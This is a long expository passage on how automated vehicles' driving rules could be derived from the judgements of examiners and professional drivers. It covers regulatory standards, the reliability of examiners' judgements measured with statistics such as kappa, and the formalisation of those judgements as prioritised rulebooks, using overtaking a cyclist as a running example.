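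The consultation paper doesn't list the competencies, and the agencies do not appear to have published them separately. It is unclear how a vehicle that waits behind a cyclist for five minutes would score, or whether working examiners helped write the competencies.

Watching the vehicle drive would only be part of the assessment. The Department for Transport's guidance for pilot schemes also applies the careful and competent standard. Officials check whether a vehicle meets it mainly by reviewing the safety case, a document in which the company argues from evidence that its vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. They may also ask for a demonstration. DVSA has advertised on Jobsgopublic for a specialist to evaluate how automated driving systems behave and to inform policy with practical observations from the road.

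The Netherlands ties its standard to examiners differently. According to the British consultation paper, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW is considering how to assess automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane and control its speed. RDW defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to be admitted to examiner training at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors compare the system's behaviour with categories taken from several human driving standards.

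This definition has an advantage over "careful and competent" alone. CBR decides in practice who is good enough, so anyone unsure how high the standard is can watch the candidates it admits. That would have helped the workshop participants in Stirling, who disagreed widely about the standard. Like the British competencies, though, the definition is a way of grading driving. An admitted candidate passes cyclists well, but someone still has to find out what that candidate does and at what distances.

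RDW has been working towards this for some time. An article in the Dutch magazine Compact describes RDW's idea of a driving licence for vehicles, which it has worked on with CBR and the Dutch transport ministry. In the presentation *Towards Autonomous Driving*, RDW adviser Vroegop (2024) says the main requirement is behaviour that other people can recognise, understand and predict. Examiners are well suited to judging that because they are road users too and are in the car when the behaviour happens.

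An examiner learns less from a short driving test about an automated vehicle than about a human learner. When a person handles ten junctions well, the examiner can reasonably expect them to handle the eleventh, because people who can do the first ten can nearly always do the next. Software may fail at the eleventh because of a low sun or an unusual van. The rest of the evidence about the vehicle therefore has to come from simulation and the company's records.

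An automated vehicle also provides much better data than a learner does. Driessen, Picco and colleagues interviewed examiners about using sensor data in ordinary driving tests, in *Driving examiners' views on data-driven assessment of test candidates*. An examiner who marks an automated vehicle's pass as too close can check the log and see that the gap was, for example, 1.1 metres. Enough marked passes would imply a minimum gap, even if no examiner had ever stated one.

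Britain's draft safety principles also describe behaviours and set no numerical targets. The consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The trade association techUK supports this choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* and wants assessors to apply the principles flexibly and in context, as examiners do every day. Companies also have an interest in this approach, because it is easier to tell when a vehicle has missed a numerical target than when its behaviour doesn't match a description.

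### Whom researchers have asked so far

Published cases of professional drivers writing an automated vehicle's driving rules are extremely rare, and none of the interview studies here is one. Developers may well consult their test drivers privately. In published studies, researchers have asked professional drivers about their jobs, but have asked engineers and academics about driving.

Dubljević and colleagues' research question was how automated vehicles would affect drivers, so their study is not really an exception. It resembles one because they told participants that the interviews were about how people make moral judgements while driving, and opened with the split-second incidents. Most of the other questions concerned fairness, career plans and job satisfaction. They interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers between December 2019 and March 2020, for 30 to 70 minutes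 each. In the 2021 version, they call the Uber and Lyft drivers semi-professional because most were students earning extra money.

All nine talked about safety. The truck drivers mentioned the weather seven times, compared with once among the others, and worried about how an automated vehicle would make decisions in bad conditions. A rule-writer would follow this up by asking what they do differently in fog and at what visibility they stop. The study had other aims, and the next topic was livelihoods. Contrary to some experts' claims, the drivers did not find their work unsatisfying, and many opposed full automation. Dubljević and colleagues conclude that policymakers should take drivers' views seriously without giving them the final word.

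Two studies from 2025 consulted technical experts instead. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people about crash dilemmas. Thirty-three had direct experience developing automated vehicles, ten worked in AI, automation or traffic control, and three were regulators. Some had been vehicle testers, which may have involved driving.

The interviewers described two crashes to the experts. In one, a vehicle comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a vehicle must either hit a fallen boulder and kill its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After hearing the answers, the interviewers changed the details to see whether the experts would change their minds. Six experts avoided the questions. Of the other 40, 13 kept their opinions on both cases, eight changed them on both, eight changed them on one, and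 11 wavered.

Seventeen of the experts appealed to saving more lives, and ten thought obeying the rules of the road mattered most. Eight would never let the vehicle swerve at the pedestrian, because the occupant had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian hadn't. Five thought, contrary to the German ethics commission, that it mattered whether a victim was a good person, so their technical expertise did not keep them from ranking victims. Milford and colleagues point out that each expert received different follow-up questions, so the counts do not measure which consideration is strongest.

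Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked about a problem much closer to the instructor's. They showed 18 experts a video of an automated vehicle behind a cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. Twelve experts were academics and six worked in industry, in fields such as motion planning, ethics, human factors and law. None is listed as a professional driver.

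The experts were asked what would happen next and why. Some expected the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist, because its software obeys the law or because overtaking is risky. Five expected a human to take control and overtake, which would not work in a vehicle without a driver. Several volunteered that the vehicle should overtake even if that broke the law, because following would hold up traffic, annoy the passenger and make the cyclist nervous. Only the group's legal specialist said it should stay behind the cyclist.

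Experts cited safety both for and against overtaking. A motion planning researcher thought the vehicle should avoid a risky manoeuvre, while a safety consultant thought that holding up traffic created risks of its own. Suryana and colleagues conclude that experts put safety first and treat legal compliance as conditional, but they didn't ask every expert what the vehicle should do, so the opinions come only from those who volunteered one. They also list one human factors researcher as a supporter of overtaking and later cite the same person as favouring strict obedience to rules, so the exact counts may be unreliable.

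| | Milford and colleagues | Suryana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 46, mostly developers | 18, mostly academics |
| Situation | Someone will die | A slow cyclist and an empty opposite lane |
| Obeying traffic rules | Paramount for ten of them | Important, but able to give way to safety and traffic flow |
| Outcome | Themes in how people justify their choices | Thirteen categories of reasons |

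The experts in the two studies do not necessarily disagree about the law. One participant in Milford and colleagues' study refused to program a car to cross a double yellow line in order to hit somebody. The same person could consistently accept crossing an empty lane to pass a cyclist, because that harms nobody if it goes well.

Both studies lack detail about driving. One British safety consultant in the cyclist study mentioned that overtaking is legal if the cyclist is doing less than 10 mph. The description gave the cyclist's speed only as half the vehicle's. If the vehicle were doing 30 mph, the cyclist would be doing 15, too fast for overtaking to be legal. An instructor would probably have asked about the speed and how far ahead the road was visible before answering.

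### Whether professionals are really better

The case for asking professionals depends on their driving better than other people, and crash records are a poor way to check this. Suppose a lorry driver crashes once every five years and an ordinary driver once every ten, so that the lorry driver looks twice as dangerous per year. With the distances in Dubljević and colleagues' study, the lorry driver crashes once every 500,000 km and the ordinary driver once every 125,000 km, so the lorry driver now looks four times as safe. But lorries do much of their mileage on motorways, where crashes per kilometre are rarest, so the per-kilometre comparison overstates how safely lorry drivers drive.

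Training is easier to study. A Cochrane review by Katharine Ker and colleagues pooled randomised trials of courses for licensed drivers and found no good evidence that the courses prevented crashes. In 1974 Allan Williams and Brian O'Neill reported that licensed American racing drivers had more crashes and speeding offences on ordinary roads than other drivers of the same age and sex. These findings are old, and neither concerns instructors or examiners. But they suggest that handling a car well is different from choosing to drive it safely, and driving rules are mostly about those choices.

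Professional drivers may also learn less from experience than it seems. Suppose that passing a cyclist with too little room causes a collision once in 100,000 passes. A taxi driver who passes ten cyclists this closely each day, 250 days a year, would have one collision every 40 years on average. Until then, each close pass would seem to confirm that the driver had left enough room. Instructors and examiners have an advantage because they judge a pass against a written standard as well as by its result.

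Professional drivers also habitually break rules, such as by driving slightly over the limit to keep a schedule. An engineer who records their driving will copy the habit into the software, while one who only interviews them may never hear of it. Some of Suryana and colleagues' experts thought that vehicles should adapt to local custom. One would have vehicles match the speed of surrounding traffic where keeping to the limit was more dangerous, but obey the law at roundabouts that human drivers habitually get wrong. Under the draft British principles, which are stricter, any data a developer uses from human drivers should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules.

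Drivers can't describe some of their skills in an interview. The Uber and Lyft drivers considered intuition something society would lose with automation, and people who rely on intuition usually can't explain it. In the cyclist example, the instructor says she needs about 200 metres to pass. A week of recordings might show that she passes a confident cyclist with 170 metres but waits behind a teenager even with 250, without realizing it. The developer can show her the recordings and ask what she noticed. If she can't say, it may be best to have a system learn from examples and keep the written rule as a limit on it.

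Finally, many professionals have a stake in whether automated vehicles succeed. The truck drivers worried about their livelihoods, and one thought it wrong to put so many drivers out of work. The students driving for Uber and Lyft had less to lose, and one of them was eager for full automation. Instructors would have fewer pupils if people stopped learning to drive, while test drivers depend on the technology succeeding. Professionals could therefore propose rules that suit their interests, insisting on 400 metres of clear road if they want automated vehicles to fail or settling for 150 if they want them to sell.

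Checking the arithmetic of the pass reveals part of such a bias, because anyone can calculate that passing a single cyclist with a two-second margin takes about 194 metres. But this doesn't show whether the margin itself is biased, since a driver who asks for six seconds might be protecting a job or might just be cautious.

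## Measuring how consistent the judgements are

If a driver asks for a six-second margin today but accepts three seconds next week, neither figure is a good basis for a rule. Developers can check for such inconsistency before they write any rules, but "consistent" can mean three things, and each needs a different kind of study.

| Question | How to find out | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Does one person judge the same case alike twice? | Repeat the case some days later | Share of repeated answers that match |
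| Do different people agree? | Have them judge the same case independently | Agreement corrected for chance, or correlation for scores |
| Does an irrelevant change in wording or viewpoint alter the answer? | Give different versions to people at random | Difference between the versions' results |

Researchers call these intra-rater reliability, inter-rater reliability and framing effects. Someone can do well on one and badly on another. An examiner who fails every pass closer than 2 metres will give the same verdict each time, but will keep disagreeing with a colleague who accepts 1.5. (Whether one person's answers fit together, without the cycles that can arise in voting, is a separate matter.)

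### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two examiners watch recordings of the same 100 manoeuvres and mark each one pass or fail. Each examiner passes 70, and they give the same mark to 80.

| | Second examiner passes | Second examiner fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First examiner fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but they would often agree even if they marked at random. Two people who each pass 70% of manoeuvres without looking will both pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them and both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they will agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

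κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The examiners therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement among larger groups of raters.

Kappa can fall sharply when faults are rare, as they should be with a vehicle that drives well. Suppose two examiners each pass 95 of 100 manoeuvres and give the same verdict on 92. They would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.16. The examiners agree on 91 passes but on just one of the nine manoeuvres that either of them failed. Someone writing a rule would learn most from those nine, so it is best to publish the full table of both examiners' verdicts along with the kappa.

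### Asking the same question for two weeks

In most surveys of moral preferences, participants answer each question only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated some of their questions over two weeks. Participants read about two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Research on automated vehicles also often uses pairwise comparisons like these.

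In the larger of the two studies, participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions, and six of the comparisons appeared twice per session. The researchers switched the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to notice. They analysed the answers of 52 people who had completed at least half of the questions.

Three of the repeated comparisons were easy, and participants on average made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. The other three were meant to divide people. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, while the second would gain 20 years but was obese and had waited less time. In these harder cases, participants made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time. All but five of the 52 participants changed an answer at least once.

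Those percentages make the judgements look more consistent than they are. Someone who made all 20 choices by tossing a coin would, by luck, pick one patient more often than the other, and would choose that patient about 59% of the time on average. A person who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

Carelessness probably explains little of this. Participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back on fewer than 2% of the repeated ones. In the hard cases, they also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In one case, they took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature. The clearest pattern they found was that answers changed most when the two patients had similar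 total scores.

Inconsistent judgements in close calls make it harder to write rules. A survey isn't needed to establish that 0.3 metres is too close to a cyclist, but people may well waver between 1.3 and 1.5 metres, which is where the threshold has to go. Inconsistency is also a problem for active learning, because close calls are often the most informative questions. In this method, software chooses each question based on earlier answers, to learn as much as possible from a few questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cautions that researchers should consider how much people's preferences and responses are likely to vary before using it.

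Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Predictions matched in about 80% of cases for models of the same person on different days, and in 73% for models of different people. More than half of the disagreement within a person may come from fitting a model to 60 answers, since the predictions for an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules matched in only 89% of cases. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which should have made them less noisy. The small gap between 80% and 73% is therefore weak evidence that people agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers.

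The samples were small and mostly American, and no participant had a stake in the outcome. The researchers warn that cases about automated vehicles might give very different results. They cite Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who found that 8% to 20% of participants changed sides on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, which are closer to crash dilemmas.

### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

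People's answers about what a car should do in a crash depend on whether they imagine sitting in it or standing in front of it, even though the right action is the same in both cases. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, ran four experiments in which people judged as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants tended to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly save more lives, although they became more willing to save the larger group as more lives were at stake. A fifth experiment found no sign that participants were just answering to make themselves look good.

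*Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* describes a similar split over a car that could swerve off a cliff. Passengers were less likely than pedestrians or observers to want the car to swerve. But people shared many judgements across viewpoints, and they differed when the lives of people in the car were weighed against those of pedestrians.

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which covers seven studies and more than 10,000 decisions, found that asking people to judge as observers did not necessarily remove the bias. It also found that the less time people had, the more they tended to sacrifice the passenger instead of the pedestrian. Observers in the cliff research seemed less confident in their judgements, so a developer who relies on them may get answers that are more impartial but less firm.

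A viewpoint effect can distort the results of a large survey more than random inconsistency does. If most people picture themselves in the driver's seat, the errors are all in the same direction.

The effect of perspective is fairly simple to measure. Suppose a developer asks 200 people whether a car may pass a cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare, and tells a random half to imagine being the passenger and the rest to imagine being the cyclist. If 62 of the 100 people in the passenger group say yes and 41 of the 100 in the cyclist group do, the effect is 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 35 points, so the effect is almost certainly real, but its size is uncertain.

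The same method can test whether wording changes people's judgements. A developer could describe the manoeuvre to half the respondents as "crossing the line" and to the other half as "giving the cyclist more room".

### Two examiners in one car

Research on professionals is mostly about driving examiners, and much of it is old. A learner who passes one driving test and fails the next may have met a stricter examiner, had a harder route or driven worse. Putting two examiners in the same car shows how much the result depends on the examiner, because both see the same drive.

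*The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project* (Shumaker, 1994) measured how consistently examiners scored the same drive at six offices of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Two examiners independently scored each driver on two routes, and 284 drivers had complete results. The examiners' scores for the same drive had a correlation of 0.69. A correlation doesn't show whether one examiner is always stricter, because two examiners' scores would correlate perfectly if one always deducted exactly ten more points than the other. Shumaker therefore also compared failure rates, and found no evidence that examiners within an office had different standards for passing.

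California then redesigned the test so that examiners used standard criteria to score set manoeuvres at places chosen in advance, instead of looking for errors throughout the drive. A second report titled *The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project* (Hagge, 1994) evaluated the new test at the same offices. The table shows correlations between scores, excluding candidates disqualified for a serious error.

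| What differs between the two scores | Old test | Redesigned test |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Route | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Examiner and route | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The last two rows are less comparable than the first because Hagge split one drive into two halves and used a formula to estimate the figures for a full-length test. The correlation between examiners' pass or fail decisions was 0.84, with disqualified candidates included. About half of the candidates failed, so the examiners agreed on roughly 92% of all candidates. Agreement varied a lot by office, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.95.

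Choosing the scoring places in advance was apparently not enough to produce this improvement. *Pilot of the Driving Performance Evaluation* (Hagge, 1993) describes an earlier trial of the redesigned test, in which the correlation was just 0.68 over 142 drives. The department then improved the test after recommendations on its scoring criteria and how examiners should administer it.

In the Swedish thesis *Licence to drive* (2019), five supervising examiners accompanied 83 colleagues on 535 tests, and the two examiners in the car reached the same result in 93% of them. That is a kappa of 0.86 if half of the candidates passed, or 0.78 if 80% did. When the pairs compared their assessments at the end of the day, they most often attributed their disagreements to where they had been sitting, because an examiner in the back sees less of the road and of the driver's face.

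In a less reassuring study, Bjørnskau (2003) had pairs of examiners assess candidates on a route around the Norwegian city of Moss, and the examiners' evaluations differed significantly. The examiner's gender and experience seemed to be the most important reasons. The examiners came from different local road administrations, so local habits may also have contributed.

### Learners who took the test twice

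A British study had learners take the whole driving test twice. Baughan and Simpson (1999), in *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*, reported early findings from 20 test centres and called the test's reliability "rather low". Baughan and Sexton, in *Driving Tests*, later published results for 366 learners, who took the second test within a few days of the first. Neither the learners nor the second examiner knew the first result.

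| | Passed second test | Failed second test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 80 | 57 |
| Failed first test | 75 | 154 |

Of those tested twice, only 64% got the same result both times. Chance alone would give 52% agreement, so kappa is about 0.25, far below the figures for two examiners watching the same drive.

Baughan and Sexton attribute much of the inconsistency to the learners. They report that two British examiners in the same car agree very closely on the result, although they give no figure. They also show how unreliable a test can be even if every examiner is perfect. In their model, a learner makes serious faults at random around some average rate, and one serious fault means failure. A learner who averages one per test has a 37% chance of making none. The chance of passing twice is 0.37² ≈ 14% and of failing twice 0.63² ≈ 40%, so the two results match only about 53% of the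 time. They match 83% of the time for a good driver who averages 0.1 faults, and 90% for a poor one who averages three. Many learners book a test when they are only just good enough to pass, which is when results are least predictable.

Examiners can look less consistent than they are when differences between drives are counted as differences between examiners. *An Evaluation of California's Commercial Driver License Drive Test* (Clarke, 1995) reports an "interrater reliability" of 0.28 for lorry and bus drivers. But the two examiners scored separate drives, so the figure also reflects changes in the candidate's driving and the traffic. When the same examiner scored a driver on two different routes, the correlation was 0.51. The higher figure may mean that examiners did differ, or that they remembered the first drive when they scored the second. With only 131 drivers, the gap could also be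 due to chance.

Developers of automated vehicles can avoid much of this confusion by using recordings. Any number of examiners can mark the same pass from the same camera angle, and one examiner can mark it again a month later.

### Whether professionals are more consistent

The evidence does not show that professionals are more consistent than the public. None of these studies gave both groups the same cases, and their figures measure different things. The Swedish 93% is agreement between two trained people about a drive they both watched. The 86% in the kidney study is how often an untrained person gave the same answer again in a case the researchers had picked for being difficult. Many driving-test candidates are obviously good or bad, and the kidney study's participants were also almost perfectly consistent on easy cases.

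None of the examiner studies had an examiner mark the same drive twice. Examiners could agree with each other on most drives and still mark a close one differently the second time, just as participants in the kidney study changed their answers on close cases.

The studies show that trained examiners can agree well on whether a drive meets a written standard, but it is unclear how much of that agreement comes from their experience. DVSA's training towards a uniform standard probably helps, and Sweden still sometimes puts a second examiner in the car, according to *What will happen during the driving test*, a page from Trafikverket, the country's transport administration. In California, the same offices became more consistent after the test, criteria and training changed. Members of the public might also agree more if they had clear criteria and a day's practice.

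In a fair comparison, examiners and members of the public would judge the same 100 recorded passes twice, two weeks apart. Half of each group would use written criteria and the other half their own judgement. If the criteria affected consistency more than the judges' profession did, developers could use a much wider range of people as judges.

### What to do with inconsistent answers

Repeating a question reduces random error. If someone favours waiting 80% of the time, a single answer misrepresents that preference 20% of the time. The majority of three answers does so 10% of the time, and the majority of five 6%. But for someone who favours waiting only 55% of the time, asking three times reduces the error only from 45% to 43%. Such a person has hardly any preference, so asking more questions would waste time. Boerstler and colleagues think asking once is adequate when answers are likely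 to be clear or little depends on them, and recommend repeating questions about difficult, important decisions.

Asking people how sure they are helps to identify these cases with little extra effort, as does timing their answers or letting them say that two manoeuvres are about equally good. A developer can then give uncertain answers less weight and avoid training a learning system on them as if they were clear labels.

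Dropping careless answers is safer than dropping every unstable case, which would leave the rule with no evidence near its threshold. Boerstler and colleagues included questions in which a transplant would shorten one patient's life, and threw out any session in which a participant got one wrong. A driving survey could include a pass that hits the cyclist as a similar check.

The remaining unstable cases are worth discussing because examiners can disagree for different reasons. If one of them couldn't see the cyclist's front wheel, a better camera angle solves the problem. If they both saw a gap of 1.2 metres but disagree about whether it was enough, either the standard is unclear or they value the cyclist's comfort differently, and someone has to decide how large the gap should be.

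Repeating a question also shows whether people firmly disagree or are just undecided. Suppose 100 people split evenly between waiting behind a cyclist and crossing the line. If they are two firm camps of 50, everyone will give the same answer a week later, but if they are all undecided, only about half will. Two firm camps have a real conflict. If everyone is undecided, the developer has more freedom to choose on other grounds, such as which manoeuvre is easier for other drivers to predict. The cyclist may still care a great deal about the choice, though. Boerstler and colleagues make this point about kidney patients, who are not indifferent to a decision just because the people making it are.

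## Writing the judgements as rules a vehicle can apply

Nearly everyone agrees that drivers should give cyclists plenty of room, even people who are unsure whether that means 1.3 or 1.5 metres. Before software can follow that advice, someone has to decide what to measure, how much room is enough, how serious a shortfall is, and when the rule doesn't apply. Each decision can change what the vehicle does, and the people who made the original judgement are usually not involved.

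### From a sentence to a score

The writer of a rule first names quantities that the vehicle can measure. Even a gap can be measured in more than one way. In the cyclist example, the gap of 0.7 metres would shrink to 0.6 if the vehicle's width included mirrors that stick out another 10 centimetres on each side. Conditions such as bad weather have to be replaced with something the vehicle can detect. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that interprets images to turn each camera picture into true-or-false statements, such as that the road is wet or that a pedestrian is waiting to cross. If the model overlooks the wet road, the software applies the thresholds for a dry one.

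Setting those thresholds requires interpretation. For Rule 126 of the Highway Code, on following distance, Dagda and colleagues multiply the normal stopping distance by only the factor for the worst condition. If rain doubles a distance of 23 metres and fog multiplies it by 1.5, their formula requires 46 metres in rain and fog together, whereas applying both factors would require 69. They describe the equations as their own numerical interpretation. When they used these rules to train a driving model, the share of checks it passed on simulated data rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, but this measures compliance with their version of the Code.

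A formula can also be much stricter than official advice. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) list 25 rules with thresholds in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their minimum gap for passing a cyclist is (1.5 + 0.05v) × 1.25 metres, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 25 mph this is about 2.6 metres, which would put the car in the example 1.9 metres over the line instead of 0.8. Their rule on following distance flagged recorded human drivers at a rate of about 86%. They attribute this largely to how they calculated compliance, and warn that some thresholds need recalibrating before anyone treats them as absolute standards.

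The writer then defines a violation score, which measures how badly a trajectory breaks the rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, show why a yes-or-no score is poor. A car that has to exceed a 45 km/h limit for a good reason would have no incentive to exceed it by as little as possible. Counting the seconds above the limit is better, but it rates four seconds at 90 km/h as a smaller violation than ten seconds at 50 km/h. Multiplying the seconds by the excess speed is better still, because the four seconds at 90 km/h then score 4 × 45 = 180 and the ten seconds at 50 km/h score 10 × 5 = 50.

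*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalises 19 driving objectives, and its rules on clearance from other vehicles involve a similar choice. The score can be the worst shortfall during the drive or the sum of all shortfalls. In the cyclist example, with a minimum clearance of 1.5 metres, one pass might dip to 1.1 metres at a single measurement while another stays at 1.3 metres for ten. The second pass has the smaller worst shortfall (0.2 metres against 0.4), but the first has the smaller sum (0.4 against 2.0). A cyclist might well prefer either pass, and few surveys would be likely to include the question.

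Finally, the writer states the exceptions. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, describes a system by Manas and Paschke that adds layers of exceptions to a base rule. The base rule might forbid crossing a solid line, and an exception might allow crossing it to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The writer must then define caution in measurable quantities. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which turns parts of the Highway Code into software, also allows for excusable violations, where a vehicle breaks a rule but incurs no penalty. This distinction matters to an auditor because an excused violation stays on the record for someone to justify, while an action covered by an exception is not recorded as a violation.

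### Comparing trajectories with a rulebook

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. They define a rule as a violation score, where zero means full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. Two rules can have different ranks, have the same rank, or be unranked relative to each other.

To compare two trajectories, the software finds every rule that the first violates more than the second. The first is at least as good if, for each of these rules, there is a higher-ranked one that it violates less than the second does. When every rule has its own rank, this amounts to going down the list to the first rule on which the scores differ and choosing the trajectory with the lower score.

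The table shows how this applies to the cyclist, with the highest-ranked rule at the top. Waiting delays the car by 40 seconds, roughly the time it would lose by following a cyclist at 9 mph for 230 metres instead of driving at 30 mph.

| Rule | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance (metres short of 1.5) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Solid line (metres over it) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
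| Delay (seconds) | 40 | 0 | 0 |

All three options tie on collisions. The clearance rule eliminates squeezing past, which leaves a gap of 0.7 metres. The solid-line rule then eliminates crossing, so the car waits. It would wait even if the delay were 40 minutes, because delay is in the last row and the comparison ends before reaching it.

Censi and colleagues did not have this problem when they tested two rulebooks on passing a stationary vehicle. The planner stayed in its lane and passed too close when lane keeping ranked above clearance, and crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when the order was reversed. Staying behind the vehicle was never the best option because both rulebooks ranked getting past a blockage above these two rules. That higher rule would not cover a slow cyclist, who delays a car without blocking it.

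Suppose instead that the solid line and delay both rank below clearance, but neither outranks the other. Squeezing past is still the worst option, but the rulebook no longer determines whether the vehicle should wait or cross the line. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because a regulator can fix the most important priorities and developers can add rankings until the vehicle always has an answer. Here, though, the developer would be settling the question on which rural drivers and non-drivers disagreed in the 2026 workshops. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability belong in regulation that follows informed public debate, and that engineers should not choose them.

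### Two ways to end the wait

One fix is to add an exception to the solid-line rule. The rule might not apply if the cyclist is travelling at 10 mph or less and the oncoming lane is clear for the distance worked out from the instructor's interview, about 194 metres for a single cyclist. Crossing then scores zero on every rule, so it ranks above waiting.

Under this exception, the vehicle would cross the line rather than wait, even if the delay were one second. The exception is based on the assumptions that the line's only purpose is to keep the car away from oncoming traffic, and that the risk remaining with a two-second margin is worth taking to save any time at all. People who think a vehicle should have a good reason to cross would not accept that.

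Another repair is to split delay into two rules at a threshold. The developer ranks any delay beyond, say, 30 seconds above the rule against crossing the solid line and leaves the first 30 seconds at the bottom. Waiting 40 seconds then scores 10 on the higher rule, so the car crosses the line, though it would wait out a 29-second delay.

This assumes that saving time can justify crossing the line, and that 30 seconds is the right threshold. Someone must also decide whose time counts. If five cars each lose eight seconds, they lose 40 seconds in total, but no single driver reaches the threshold. Unlike the exception, the threshold has no speed condition, so the car would also cross illegally to pass a cyclist doing 12 mph. It does not require a clear road either, so only the collision rule keeps the car out of oncoming traffic. That rule therefore has to score the risk of a crash as well as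 actual impacts.

The repairs can be combined, so that the car crosses only when the road is clear and the wait is long. Either way, the car needs a forecast. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner plans three seconds ahead, which is too short to cover the instructor's 6.6-second pass or a 40-second delay. Such a planner needs another part of the software to estimate both before the car pulls out.

Hajieghrary and colleagues do not use strict priority. They sort rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and set the penalties for each tier far above those for the next, but a big enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. Under weights like these, a long enough delay would justify crossing the line without any special threshold. But collision avoidance is also a heavy penalty in their planner, so in principle something less important could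 outweigh it too. They accept this partly for speed, because strict priority would mean solving several optimisation problems in each planning cycle, and the planner runs ten cycles a second. The software records how far it relaxed each rule, so engineers can find bad trade-offs afterwards.

### When a vehicle may break a traffic rule

A delay threshold can make a vehicle break the law to save time. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, reject this. They start from American law, which they regard as a social contract for driving. It includes the traffic code, but also court decisions and the duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. They propose these principles:

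- The vehicle owes a strict duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may set aside a traffic rule only if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, obeying the rule would probably cause greater harm, and the manoeuvre does not breach the duty of care to anyone else.
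- Otherwise it obeys explicit traffic rules. Where a rule calls for judgement, it chooses manoeuvres that keep itself or others moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

The conditions for breaking a rule follow the defence of necessity, in which defendants admit an offence but argue that they had no other reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. The car waits behind a cyclist doing 12 mph because no collision is imminent and British rules explicitly prohibit crossing. If the cyclist is doing 9 mph, whether crossing is safe and necessary is a matter of judgement, so the last principle favours crossing.

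A planner needs distances to apply these principles, so D'Amato and colleagues draw three boundaries around the vehicle. Anyone inside the outermost boundary may force the vehicle to brake or steer uncomfortably. The middle boundary marks the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care, and this distance varies with speed, road surface and type of road user. The innermost boundary marks a collision, with some allowance for sensor error.

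In the main example, a vehicle is on a road with a double yellow line when a pedestrian steps out in front of it, too close for braking alone to prevent a collision. If the other lane is empty, the vehicle swerves across the line and then returns to its lane. If a car is coming the other way, the vehicle stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

This is also their answer to crash dilemmas. The vehicle doesn't count or rank potential victims, and it never brings an uninvolved person into a crash to save the people already in danger. Developers therefore don't need a survey of whose life matters more or software that can predict injuries several seconds ahead.

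A vehicle that follows the principles may let more people die. It will hit five pedestrians if the only alternative is to swerve into one bystander, although sparing more lives was among the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. D'Amato and colleagues concede that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome, but argue that individual rights come before total benefit and that the vehicle at least keeps the crash from involving new people. Censi and colleagues simulated a crash in which a planner that treated all collisions alike swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When the planner instead gave priority to avoiding collisions that were the vehicle's own fault, the vehicle stayed in its lane and hit harder.

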